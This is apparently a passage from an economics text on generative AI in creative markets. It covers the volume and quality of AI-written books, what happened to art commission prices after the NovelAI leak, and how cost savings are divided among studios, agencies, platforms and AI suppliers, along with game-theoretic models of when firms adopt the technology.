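The book market has few gatekeepers, and monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) took a representative sample of over 330,000 titles and used the number of reader ratings to measure how widely each was read. They also ran detection software on more than 50,000 books, which found almost no AI text in books from 2022 but some in over 60% of those from 2025. Most of the books with AI text had very few readers.

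The average quality of books can fall without reducing the number of good ones. If monthly releases double from 1,000 to 2,000 and the mix of quality stays the same, the 100th best book should be better than before, because it is now in the top 5% instead of the top 10%. If average quality also falls, the 100th best could be better or worse. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) found that books ranked below the top 100 in their category and month improved, but the top 100 did not.

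Something similar happened in music when digital tools made it cheap to record and release songs. Reimers and Waldfogel cite earlier research which found that variety grew and that quality may have risen too, because nobody can predict which songs will succeed, so more attempts produce more hits. But people still wrote those songs, so the extra ones were probably about as good as the old ones, whereas the extra AI books are worse on average.

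How much readers gain from extra books depends on how appealing those books are. In a standard formula, the value of a range of products is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ), where δ is the appeal of each product and e^δ is proportional to its sales. If e^δ is 0.001 for each of 1,000 books, the sum is 1 and the value is ln 2, or 0.69. Tripling the number of equally good books doubles the value to ln 4, or 1.39. But if each of the 2,000 extra books attracts only a twentieth as many readers as each original book, the value rises by only 7%, to ln 2.1, or 0.74.

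I chose a twentieth to match the result that Reimers and Waldfogel get from a more elaborate version of the formula.

The latest version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* estimates that AI books raised readers' consumer surplus by less than 1% in 2023, over 3% in 2024 and about 7% in 2025, and describes the gain as modest. The first version, from January 2026, put the eventual gain at a quarter to a half.

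Even 7% could be too high, because the formula assumes readers know every book on sale and so does not subtract the time they spend sorting through bad ones.

Reimers and Waldfogel found little sign that AI had pushed out established authors. Authors who published before 2023 now release more books, and their output without AI has held steady. Their income may not have kept up. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, matched 14,419 self-published novels to daily sales. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Both figures exaggerate the change because the sample contains only books published since January 2023 and so starts almost empty.

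A fairer comparison uses each book's sales up to 90 days after release. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, average revenue fell in seven of eight genres, even for books with no AI text. It rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the last genre AI reached. Genres differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the falls.

The same data allow a rough comparison of what readers pay. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue, compared with 71.7% and 72.5% for books with none. The average copy of an AI-heavy book sold for about 8% less than a copy of a book with no AI text, although its text may have cost almost nothing to produce. Across the whole sample, the average price per copy rose by about a fifth, though the mix of books also changed. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether readers are better off overall.

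Human artists also compete for attention where nobody pays for each picture. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who did not adopt AI as their main tool lost viewers and posted less. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same style from one panel to the next. Illustrators cut back more if they drew characters from series that attracted more AI images. These more exposed illustrators also began to draw characters from a wider range of series and avoid the tags that AI images used most. Goldberg (2026) found a similar shift on the stock-image platform, where artists working without AI moved into niches.

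## How artists, clients, platforms and AI suppliers divide the saving

In most of the earlier examples, the publisher generated its own AI art, but firms often buy art from somebody else. For example, an advertiser hires an agency, the agency hires an illustrator, and a marketplace may take a commission for introducing them. When AI makes the picture cheaper, each of them can keep part of the saving before any of it reaches the advertiser's customers.

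### Two firms in a row

Suppose a studio supplies the portrait cards, and no other studio can draw in the game's style. It pays its illustrators $7 a portrait, and the publisher spends another $3 a copy on printing and freight. The studio sets its price knowing how the publisher will respond, and it earns most by charging $37 a portrait. Each copy then costs the publisher $40, and the publisher earns most by selling the game for $55. This is higher than the original price of $40 because the studio and the publisher each add a markup, which economists call double marginalization.

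AI then cuts the studio's cost to $1 a portrait. The studio's most profitable price falls by $3 to $34, and the publisher passes on half of that, cutting its own price by $1.50 to $53.50. Players get a quarter of the $6 saving on each copy.

| | Before AI | After AI | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio's price per portrait | $37 | $34 | $31,500 |
| Publisher's price per game | $55 | $53.50 | $15,750 |
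| Copies sold to players | 5,000 | 5,500 | $7,875 |

If a distributor also passed on only half of its saving, players would get an eighth of the total. But the number of firms in the chain matters less than how much competition each one faces. If several studios could supply equally good portraits at the same cost, competition would force them to charge $7 before AI and $1 after it, and the game's price would fall from $40 to $37, as it did when the publisher made the portraits itself.

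For commissioned art, the chain usually ends before it reaches players, because the publisher's share of the saving is on a one-off cost.

### What each side could do instead

Studios and publishers often negotiate a fee, and the result depends on what each could do if the talks failed. The studio won't accept less than the work costs it, and the publisher won't pay more than its best alternative would cost. A standard model of bargaining splits the difference:

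fee = studio's cost + β × (cost of the publisher's alternative − studio's cost)

Here β is the studio's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. If the two sides are equally patient and equally good at negotiating, β is 1/2.

Suppose a studio charges a publisher $100,000 for art that it pays illustrators $80,000 to make. The publisher's next choice is a studio that would charge $120,000. AI then cuts the first studio's cost to $10,000.

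| | Studio's cost | Publisher's alternative | Fee | Studio's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $80,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Only this studio uses AI | $10,000 | $120,000 | $65,000 | $55,000 |
| The publisher could use AI itself | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The $30,000 in the last row includes the time the publisher's staff would spend checking pictures. In that case the publisher pays $80,000 less, but the studio's costs fall by only $70,000, so adopting AI leaves the studio $10,000 worse off. Its illustrators lose most of their wages in both AI cases.

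β is the same in every row. Only the publisher's alternative changes, so a seller of art can lose money because of AI even if its clients never use it, like the newsletter that had to cut its price for a reader who stayed.

### Mihuashi after the NovelAI leak

Early evidence on how clients and artists split the gains comes from Mihuashi, a large Chinese website for commissioning art. Clients post a description and a price range, interested artists respond, and the client picks one. The client and artist agree on a price for each picture, whereas the stock-image platform has a single price. Mihuashi takes 5% of the price.

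NovelAI, a subscription service, launched an anime-style picture generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later hackers leaked the model, and anyone could then run it for almost nothing. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) used the leak as a natural experiment, an accident that affects some markets and not others. They collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 and compared full-length character drawings, which the model could produce, with wallpapers, which they thought it could not do well.

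They report that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%, but these figures are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small. They can't all be correct as percentages, because revenue is price times orders, and a 64% lower price with 121% more orders would mean 20% less revenue. A log change of −0.643 multiplies the price by e^−0.643, or 0.526, a fall of 47%. The table converts their other estimates in the same way.

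| Change relative to wallpapers | Price | Orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posted orders | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Personal orders | −63% | +1,816% | +613% |
| Commercial orders | −9% | +48% | +34% |
| Completed orders | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| Completed by artists who joined before the leak | −40% | +222% | +93% |

Personal orders are for the client's own use, while commercial orders include the right to use the picture in business. Most of the change came from personal orders, which became 19 times as common. Commercial clients paid almost as much as before and ordered more.

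The fall in the average price may overstate the fall in artists' rates. Suppose clients posted 100 orders at 1,000 yuan each before the leak. Afterwards they post the same 100 orders at the same price, plus 235 simpler ones at about 325 yuan each that nobody would have commissioned before. Orders are up 235%, revenue is up 76% and the average price is down 47%, as in the table, but no artist has cut their rates. Some rates probably did fall, since the leaked model made the same drawings easier to produce, but we can't tell from the averages by how much.

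The prices are also the ones clients posted, not what they paid. Zhang and colleagues used the bottom of each posted range, so an order for 50 to 200 yuan counts as 50. On average, the top of the range was more than two and a half times the bottom. Only about a third of posted orders were completed, so completed orders are a better guide to what artists received.

The main comparison covers only two kinds of picture, so anything else that affected character drawings or wallpapers that winter would look like an effect of AI. The reported margins of error are practically zero because the usual formula produces that result with only two groups, so they are not a useful measure of the real uncertainty.

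Zhang and colleagues conclude that everyone gained, and advise artists to embrace AI. The site did gain, because its commission rises with revenue, but the study can't show which artists earned more because it doesn't follow individuals or count their hours. Artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the orders after it, so few went to newcomers using AI. However, the data cover less than five months after the leak and don't distinguish longstanding members who began to generate pictures from those who still drew by hand.

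An economist's August 2025 essay on Econlib, an economics website, predicted a split like the one between personal and commercial orders. It argued that as art becomes cheaper, people want more of it for uses that were never worth an artist's fee, such as a cartoon of a bowling team. Human artists keep the work that clients value highly, while artists whose work is near the boundary lose out. That boundary can move as AI improves, because the essay's argument relies on AI being hard to instruct, and the model on Mihuashi was one of the first of its kind.

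### What artists have reported since

More recent reports describe worse outcomes for artists who sell to businesses. The lost commissions, smaller budgets and pay cuts described earlier, in Britain, Singapore and China, all involve commercial work. These reports come from people in the trade and have no comparison group like Mihuashi's wallpapers, and people who have lost work may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Still, they fit the case in which the client could use AI itself.

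A lower fee does not always mean lower earnings. If a freelancer's fee for a picture falls by 60% but AI cuts the time it takes by two thirds, she earns 20% more per hour. To earn the same each month, she needs two and a half times as many commissions. Orders on Mihuashi rose by more than that, mostly because individuals commissioned pictures they would otherwise have gone without. But a company that needs one set of illustrations for its annual report won't order more because the price has fallen.

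### Advertisers and their agencies

Advertising agencies argue openly with their clients over who keeps the saving, partly because many agencies charge for their time. Suppose an agency bills $100 an hour for a campaign that takes 1,000 hours, and pays its staff $70 an hour. AI cuts the work to 400 hours and costs the agency $5,000 in subscriptions.

| | Client pays | Agency's costs | Agency's profit |
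|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| AI, paid by the hour | $40,000 | $33,000 | $7,000 |
| AI, fixed fee | $100,000 | $33,000 | $67,000 |

AI saves $37,000 in both cases. Under a fixed fee, the agency keeps all of it, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. Under an hourly rate, the client gains $60,000, because it also stops paying the agency's markup on 600 hours. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, says in *Faster Work, Smaller Invoice* that an agency paid by effort gives its clients a discount when it becomes more efficient and gets nothing in return.

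Digiday's *AI's impact on agency compensation is about to get bigger*, an advertising trade article, says any purchasing manager would think the client should benefit financially from the saving. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), the clients' trade body, has told agencies that buy advertising space the same. In a survey for WFA's *Future of Media Agency Remuneration*, 75% of advertisers planned to change how they pay such agencies within three years. According to Campaign Asia's *Three-quarters of brands eye agency payment overhaul, WFA study finds*, only 15% gave cost as their main reason, and 61% expected fees to rise overall, especially for strategy and technical expertise. But 58% expected to pay less for routine tasks that AI automates.

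A later WFA survey covers 69 multinational companies that together spend $147 billion a year on marketing. More About Advertising's *More clients move to payment by results* reports a shift from paying for time to paying for results.

| Main way of paying agencies | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor-based fees | 54% | 17% |
| Fixed fees or payment by output | 20% | 35% |
| Labor plus a performance bonus | 9% | 23% |

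AI can't have started the decline in labor-based fees, since their share had already fallen to 33% by 2022. That share has since dropped by about four points a year, twice as fast as before. Only 20% of the companies said they had changed their payment terms because of AI, though another 61% intend to. Marketing-Interactive's *Brands move away from paying agencies for time* gives figures for each company's standard arrangement, so a client that pays a fixed fee for most work may still pay by the hour for some.

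Agencies also want to stop selling hours. VoxComm (2026), which represents agencies internationally, advises them to sell finished solutions, because AI "cuts revenue by reducing hours and fees". In a survey by COR, a company that sells management software to agencies, 41% of respondents wanted to negotiate fairer fees. Agencies and clients who agree on a fixed fee can still disagree about its size. An agency hopes the fee will reflect what the campaign is worth to the client. A client that knows the work now takes 400 hours will compare the fee with the cost of those hours, or with a quote from another agency that uses AI.

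Clients' alternative to hiring an agency is improving too. Forrester's *As AI Use Expands, B2B Marketers Become More Selective About Agency Spend* reports that AI is helping companies that sell to other businesses do more of their marketing themselves. In its 2026 survey, 93% of these companies still use agencies, but the share expecting to raise their agency budgets fell by 13 percentage points in a year. Forrester's *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026) gives one reason agencies earn little from using AI: nearly all their competitors use it too.

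Agencies' revenue suggests that clients are gaining from the switch to AI. Verna's *Ad Agency Trends 2026* reports that worldwide advertising spending grew by 8.6% in 2025 while the big agency groups' revenue fell by 1.2%, so the groups earned about 9% less for each dollar that advertisers spent. AI is only one possible cause. Worldwide spending includes adverts that small businesses buy directly from search engines and social networks, and those businesses never used these agencies. A group's revenue also falls when it sells a subsidiary.

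The same dispute has reached other professions that bill for time. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reports that companies are pressing the consultancy Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms for savings from AI.

An advertiser that wins the dispute may still not pass the saving on to its customers. A campaign, like the art in the game, is usually a one-off cost, so saving $60,000 on it doesn't change the most profitable price for a bar of soap. The advertiser can keep the money or spend it on showing its adverts to more people, in which case the saving would go to the companies that sell advertising space.

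### Platforms that take a commission

A platform that charges an ordinary commission captures little of the saving, even if it controls access to customers. Suppose the publisher sells the portrait game through an online shop that keeps 30% of the price, and AI cuts the cost per copy from $10 to $4. The publisher's best price falls from $42.14 to $37.86, and sales rise from about 9,300 copies to 10,700.

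| Who gains | Gain |
|---|---|
| Publisher | $60,000 |
| Players | $42,900 |
| Shop | $4,300 |

The shop gets so little because it takes a share of revenue, which barely changes when a lower price offsets higher sales. It gets nothing from a saving in one-off costs, because neither the price nor the number of copies sold changes. Mihuashi did much better because its revenue grew so fast.

The commission also raises pass-through from 50% to 71%. When the publisher cuts its price by $1, the shop bears 30 cents of the cut, so the publisher gives up less per sale than it would without a shop.

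Commissions vary a lot. Mihuashi takes 5% and the stock-image platform keeps 67%, while American agencies that match brands with influencers take an average of 30%, according to MediaPost's *ANA Finds Influencer Marketing Agencies Averaging 30% Commissions*. A platform could take more of the saving by raising its rate. Sellers who make more profit because of AI can pay a higher rate before they give up, but those with another good way to reach customers would leave.

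### Platforms that sell visibility

Platforms can also charge sellers for visibility, often by auctioning places at the top of search results or on the front page. Sellers then bid according to what a place is worth to them.

Suppose a shop has eight places on its front page. A game in one of them sells 10,000 copies at $40, which brings in $300,000 after the cost of the copies, and a game anywhere else sells none. Twenty publishers would like to make a game, and they bid for a place before paying for any art. With paid art, making the game costs $200,000, so each publisher will bid up to $100,000. With AI art, it costs $110,000, so each will bid up to $190,000. Publishers with the same costs bid each other up to that limit, so the shop receives the whole $90,000 saving on each game, and players still pay $40.

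The result depends on when the publishers bid. If they had already made their games, the art would be a sunk cost and a place would be worth $300,000 to each publisher however it had made the art, so those that adopted AI would bid no more than before. Cheap art would still increase the number of finished games competing for the eight places, which would raise the price of a place if there had been too few bidders to fill them.

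A saving on each copy raises bids only if it makes each sale more profitable. The monopolist's markup rose from $30 to $33 when its portraits became cheaper to make, so it would bid up to $3 more for each extra sale. When the rival publishers A and B both switched to AI, their markups stayed at $12 because the whole saving went to players through lower prices.

So bidding for visibility mainly takes money that price competition has left with sellers. Real sellers keep more than in the example because they have other ways of finding customers, and their costs and products differ. Brinsa (2026), in *Agencies Are Saving Money for Someone Else*, says platforms and clients keep the money agencies save with AI, but this is one consultant's opinion. Verna's figures partly fit this view, since advertisers spent more while their agencies earned less.

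### Platforms that buy from artists

Some platforms, such as video sites, also pay people for content and can use AI to buy less of it. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) models a platform that needs a certain amount of content on each subject. Creators can produce it, and AI can generate more from their work, but each extra piece of human work adds less to the AI's output than the one before.

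Suppose the platform needs 100 pieces on one subject, and AI can turn x human pieces into a further 5√x. The platform then buys about 61 pieces from people, and AI supplies the other 39. If each extra piece is harder to make, so that a creator's total cost rises with the square of the number of pieces, the cost of the human work falls by 63%. The platform's percentage saving is larger than the 39% of work it moved to AI because it no longer buys the most expensive pieces.

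Ai and colleagues prove that no subject loses all its human creators. The proof assumes that AI needs new human work on a subject and that the first few pieces help it enormously. A platform whose image model has already learned from billions of pictures may not depend on new ones in this way.

They also add a data broker that buys from creators and sells to the platform. This lowers both the platform's revenue and total welfare, because creators can learn from a large contract signed in advance how much their work is worth to the buyers, which weakens the platform's control over what it pays. As with the studio and the publisher, an extra firm in the chain can reduce the total to be shared as well as take part of it.

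### AI suppliers

An AI supplier can charge its customers no more than their next-best option would cost. If only one company sold a usable image model, it could charge the publisher almost $100,000 for the art, since the alternative would be to pay illustrators. If two companies sold equally good models, competition would push the fee towards the cost of running them. A supplier could charge about $5,000 more than its rival if its model saved the publisher an extra $5,000 in checking time.

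An AI supplier's share of the saving can be very small. Before NovelAI's model leaked, the company charged $10 a month for about 200 pictures, or 5 cents each, while clients on Mihuashi were offering an average of at least 844 yuan (about $120) per order. After the leak, anyone with a suitable computer could use the model without paying NovelAI.

Suppliers of general-purpose models were in a price war in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that OpenAI halved the price of two models for its top business customers, and that Anthropic said its new Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than the previous version. Chinese companies that release models for anyone to download added to the competition. xAI advertised a price advantage for its latest model, but most of that advantage disappeared within a day.

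Customers' total bills have often risen even as AI prices have fallen. If the price of a unit of AI work halves and a studio uses four times as much, its bill doubles. Lari Hämäläinen of the consultancy McKinsey gives increased use as the main reason in *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills* (Estrada, 2026). Companies now give models much longer tasks, and the same task can cost up to 30 times more on one run than on another. A bill that rises because of increased use doesn't mean that the supplier has taken the saving, because the customer is also getting more work done.

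Hämäläinen adds that AI companies are keeping some of their efficiency gains as higher margins, while Mills describes pressure on margins. Both can be true if the cost of running a model falls faster than its price, or if suppliers earn more on some products than on others. Neither article gives margin figures.

A supplier can also raise a customer's bill by changing its terms. Murphy (2026), in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t*, describes Pylon, a customer-support software company whose yearly bill from Anthropic was due to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million, or from about $2,700 to $9,300 per user, without a surge in use. Pylon was about to pass 150 users, which would move it from a plan that included usage to one that charged for it separately. It responded by limiting how much its staff could spend. Murphy runs a translation company built on AI, so he has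 a stake in suppliers' prices.

Unlike subscriptions, usage fees raise the cost per copy. AI suppliers that move customers from subscriptions to usage fees, as Anthropic did with Pylon, could therefore cause the prices of made-to-order products to rise even if the average customer's bill stayed the same.

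## Whether firms must adopt if the savings stay as profit

Critics say the savings from AI art all go to profit, and firms say they had to adopt it to compete. These claims cannot both be completely true.

1. An abstainer loses customers to an adopter only if the adopter offers them a better deal.
2. An adopter that keeps its whole saving as profit does not offer a better deal.
3. An adopter that passes on some of its saving makes buyers better off.

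If adopters keep all the savings as profit, the first two premises imply that a firm that does not adopt loses no customers, so it does not have to adopt. If it does lose customers, adopters must be offering a better deal, so buyers are getting some of the savings.

Firms can keep some of the savings from AI as profit while their rivals still face some pressure to adopt it. When publisher A alone switched to AI portraits, it passed on $4 of its $6 saving to players and kept $2. Publisher B, which still paid its illustrators, lost players and had to cut its price.

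The third premise is true of buyers as a group but not of every buyer. If A's price falls by $3 and its pictures get worse, players who don't care about pictures gain. Players who do care can stay with B, but if B closes, they lose the game they preferred.

### What an adopter could charge and what it would charge

A publisher that saves $90,000 on commissioned art could cut its price from $40 to about $23.60, sell about 15,500 copies, and still earn the $100,000 it made when it paid illustrators. Abstainers fear this kind of price cut. But the publisher would earn $190,000 if it stayed at $40, so it would give up the entire saving by cutting the price.

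An adopter might charge that price anyway to drive a rival out, which economists call *predatory pricing*. Suppose again that rival publishers A and B have 20,000 players between them, charge $32 and have a cost per copy of $20. Each earns $80,000 after paying illustrators $40,000, and A then gets its art from AI for $10,000. If B stayed at $32, A could charge $26 and still earn its old $80,000 by selling 15,000 copies.

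But B would not stay at $32. Its best reply is to charge $29, which leaves A with $65,000 instead of the $110,000 it could have had without starting a price war. B is left with $27,500, which may not cover its design and editing costs. If B gives up, A can raise its price again, but B may hold out longer than A expects, and a new publisher with the same software can take B's place. Players gain during the price war but may lose afterwards.

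### Losing customers at an unchanged price

When A alone quadruples its art with AI, it can raise its price by $2 to $34, and B has to cut its price to $30. If B goes on paying $40,000 for its smaller set of pictures, its earnings after art fall from $80,000 to about $43,300. B is under real pressure to adopt AI and players are better off, as the premises imply. A's price alone doesn't show the players' gain, because they also get more art.

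Advertising is a harder case for the first premise. An advert can tell players about a game that suits them better, or it can just make them remember A's name in the shop. In the second case, B loses customers who gain nothing by switching. But cheaper art may not be what causes the extra advertising. A $20,000 campaign that brings in 2,000 players at a markup of $12 each earns $24,000, so it was worth running before AI too. As with extra art, the saving matters only if A was short of cash, which is more likely for a small publisher than a large one.

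The first premise clearly fails when sellers bid for visibility. In the shop that auctioned eight places on its front page, publishers that adopted AI would bid up to $190,000, and one that didn't would bid at most $100,000. The publisher that didn't adopt would lose its place and all its sales, even though the price is still $40 and players are no better off. Publishers in that shop therefore have to adopt, and the shop gets the whole saving.

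New sellers take longer to hurt publishers that keep paying illustrators. When all eight publishers in the circular market switch to AI art, two more enter and the price falls from $30 to $26. A publisher that still paid illustrators would sell 8,000 copies at that price and lose $72,000. In the market where players like variety, the number of publishers rises from eight to 14 and the price stays at $30, but one that still paid illustrators would sell about 5,700 copies and lose about $86,000.

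Where art is a one-off cost, the two claims can both be right, but at different times. At first, firms that adopt AI keep the savings as profit, and firms that still pay artists can stay in business. Once enough new firms enter the market, the extra profit is mostly gone, and a firm that still pays artists has to adopt AI or leave if its game is no more appealing than the others.

Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations*, modeled a similar sequence for a dominant firm that can adopt a series of cost-saving technologies. After the firm adopts each one, it spreads to small competitors. The dominant firm spaces out its adoptions, so the industry alternates between innovation and imitation. A large games company has less control over the pace, because small publishers can rent a new image model on the day it comes out, whether or not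 the large company uses it.

### When both publishers adopt and neither gains

Existing rivals put the most pressure on each other to adopt AI when it cuts the cost of each copy. In the portrait game, AI lowers that cost from $20 to $14. The table shows what each publisher earns, divided by the total number of players in the market. The last two columns subtract the cost of adopting AI, including expenses such as retraining staff, which is assumed here to be $1 per player.

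| Who adopts | A's profit | B's profit | A's profit after adoption cost | B's profit after adoption cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| A only | $8.17 | $4.17 | $7.17 | $4.17 |
| Both | $6.00 | $6.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

Before the adoption cost, adopting raises A's profit by $2.17 if B abstains and by $1.83 if B adopts. So whenever adopting costs less than $1.83 per player, each publisher does better by adopting, whatever the other does. Both adopt and earn $5, but they would have earned more if neither had adopted. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

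If adopting costs between $1.83 and $2.17, one publisher adopts and the other is right not to follow. Above $2.17, neither adopts.

When both publishers adopt, the players get the whole $6 saving. The publishers have to adopt to compete, but they keep none of the saving as profit and must pay for adopting.

If both publishers instead adopted AI without undercutting each other and kept the price at $32, each would earn $9 per player before the adoption cost, and players would get none of the savings. Critics would then be right about where the money went. But a publisher that kept paying its illustrators would still earn $6 at that price, as it did before, so it would be adopting to earn $3 more, not to protect the profit it had. The high price is also hard to sustain, because while B charges $32, A can earn about $9.38 by cutting its own price to $29.

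With commissioned art, no such understanding is needed. A's and B's prices stay at $32 because the cost of a copy hasn't changed.

| Who switches to AI for commissioned art | A's earnings after art | B's earnings after art |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| A only | $110,000 | $80,000 |
| Both | $110,000 | $110,000 |

B earns $80,000 with its illustrators whether or not A uses AI, so A's decision costs it nothing. B would earn $30,000 more by using AI itself, which is a strong temptation.

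Advertising agencies that bill by the hour may face something close to the dilemma in the first table, since nearly all of them use AI and their clients want the savings. The second table better describes a publisher that buys its art once, at least until new sellers enter the market.

### When the workers are also the customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe another way that firms can adopt too much AI for their own good. It doesn't depend on undercutting, which they deliberately leave out. In their model, the workers whom an industry replaces also buy its products, so each layoff reduces sales. The firm that lays off the worker keeps the whole saving, while the lost sales are spread over all N firms in the industry. When tasks are all equally easy to automate, a firm replaces its workers if

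s > ℓ/N

Here s is the saving on each task, and ℓ is the sales the industry loses when AI takes over a task. That loss equals λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage for the task, η is the share of the wage the worker makes up from a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income workers spend on the industry's products.

Suppose the wage is $100, AI does the task for $70, replaced workers make up 30% of their lost pay, and they spend half their income on the industry's products. Automating one task saves a firm $30 but reduces the industry's sales by $35. If seven firms share that loss equally, the firm that automates loses only $5 in sales, so its profit rises. But if all seven automate one task, each saves $30 and loses $35. A monopolist would bear the whole $35 loss, so it would keep its workers.

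Illustrators' lost spending matters very little for illustrated games. Illustrators who lose a $100,000 commission might have spent 1% of it on such games, so the industry would lose $1,000 in sales and save $90,000. Publishers would adopt AI even if they all decided together.

The argument is more plausible for the whole economy, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to grow when layoffs in one industry reduce spending in others. But even then a 90% saving is hard to outweigh, because firms as a group would be better off without AI only if workers cut their spending by more than 90% of the lost wage. A milder result still holds if each further task is harder to automate than the last: firms automate more tasks than would maximize their combined profit.

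The milder version has its own limits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of the loss covers firms' profits and workers' pay but leaves out what buyers gain when AI makes more output for the same money. They also suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, because in standard models cheaper production raises profits. That pattern wouldn't be conclusive, because A and B also earned less after they both adopted AI, even though players' incomes hadn't fallen.

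A firm that doesn't adopt AI is in a similar position to one in the commissioned art case. In the basic version of the model, it loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs, but it would lose those sales even if it adopted. The layoffs make every firm poorer without changing how much any one firm gains by adopting.

### Adopting early, late or never

The two publishers in the adoption game decided at the same moment, but a real firm can wait until the technology is cheaper. Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) models two firms that weigh the money they save by waiting against the profit they miss. Hoppe's survey of such models, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), sets out Reinganum's assumptions about profit. A firm earns most if it is the only adopter, less if both adopt, less again if neither does, and least if only its rival does. The first adopter also gains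 more by adopting than the second does. The portrait game fits these assumptions, except that profits are the same whether both firms adopt or neither does, because cheaper portraits bring in no new players.

Suppose 20,000 players buy one of the two games every year. The first publisher to adopt gains about $43,300 a year, and the second gains about $36,700. Rebuilding production around AI costs $300,000 today, and this cost falls by about a third each year. With interest at 10%, a publisher that waits saves money at a yearly rate of about half the current cost. The first publisher should therefore adopt once the cost falls to about $86,700, after 37 months, and the second once it falls to about $73,300, after 42 months.

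The publishers are identical but adopt five months apart, because the first adoption makes the second less valuable. In Reinganum's *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (1981), firms also adopt one after another when there are many of them, even infinitely many.

In Reinganum's model, the two firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, asked what happens if they cannot. If B expects A to adopt in month 37, B would rather adopt in month 36, so A would rather adopt in month 35, and so on until leading is no better than following. With these numbers, the leader adopts after two months, at a cost of about $280,000, and the follower still waits until month 42. The leader gains a lot from its head start but pays nearly four times as much as the follower, so both end up equally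 well off.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can hold off together if the gain from going first is small enough. In the portrait game they could hold off for ever. A five-month lead is worth about $18,000, far less than the $86,700 it costs, and the leader's profit returns to its earlier level once the rival catches up. A longer lead would not pay for itself either. The outcome can depend on what the publishers expect of each other, because a publisher that expects its rival to race should race too, but one that expects its rival to wait is better off waiting.

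This kind of restraint is unlikely with a tool that costs $25 a month. If adopting is almost free, waiting saves almost nothing and both publishers adopt immediately. The timing models fit expensive changes better, such as rebuilding an animation studio's whole production process. Economists developed them partly to explain long delays in heavy industry. Hoppe gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, which was developed in 1949 but which no major American steelmaker adopted until 1964.

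Uncertainty gives firms more reasons to wait. In some of the models Hoppe surveys, a firm delays because a better version may be coming, a common concern when choosing an image model. In others, it lets a rival go first and learns from the result. A publisher unsure how players will react to AI pictures can watch how the first game with them does. When success looks unlikely enough, firms compete to be second instead of first. Hendricks showed in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* that firms also keep some of the benefit of waiting when they are unsure how capable their rivals are.

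Reinganum (1983), in *Technology Adoption Under Imperfect Information*, found that if two firms start with very different costs, the high-cost firm adopts a new technology and the low-cost firm does not. A studio with unusually fast illustrators might sensibly leave AI to a rival whose art costs more to make.

Evidence from other technologies is mixed on how much rivals affect adoption. Hoppe describes David Genesove's study of how American newspapers adopted a new kind of printing press in the 1960s. In cities where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the press, which suggests that a rival speeds up adoption. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found that firm size and expectations mattered, with little sign that the order of adoption or the number of earlier adopters did.

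### Pressure from investors and lenders

A firm that has lost no customers can also face pressure to adopt. Suppose investors will pay ten times a publisher's yearly profit to own it. If the publisher earns $100,000 a year with paid illustrators and would save $90,000 a year by switching to AI, it is worth $1 million to an owner who will keep the illustrators and $1.9 million to one who will switch. A founder who owns the whole company can turn down the higher offer, but the managers of a company with thousands of shareholders usually can't. They may adopt AI themselves before someone else buys the company and does it.

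Pressure from investors to adopt depends on the saving staying as profit, since a saving passed on to players adds nothing to the company's value. So "it all goes to profit" and "we had to adopt" can both be true if the second means that the owners insisted. The three premises are about customers, so they leave this possibility open. But if they hold, a firm cannot blame customers or cheaper rivals for a decision that investors drove.

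The purchase of Electronic Arts, the American company behind *Battlefield* and *The Sims*, shows how explicit this expectation can be. In September 2025, a group led by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund agreed to buy the company for $55 billion, including $20 billion of borrowed money that EA itself has to repay, according to TechSpot's *EA is now owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund* (2026).

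80 Level's *Electronic Arts' New Owners Reportedly Bet on AI to Boost Its Profits* cites a Financial Times report that the buyers were counting on AI to cut costs and help EA manage the debt. The report relied on people involved in the deal, and GamesRadar+'s *EA's new buyers reportedly hope AI can be used* notes that it was unclear what the company would use AI for. Financial Times' *Electronic Arts buyout shows how the private equity game has changed* (2025) suggests software engineers as one target, since their work is part of a $2 billion annual research and development bill.

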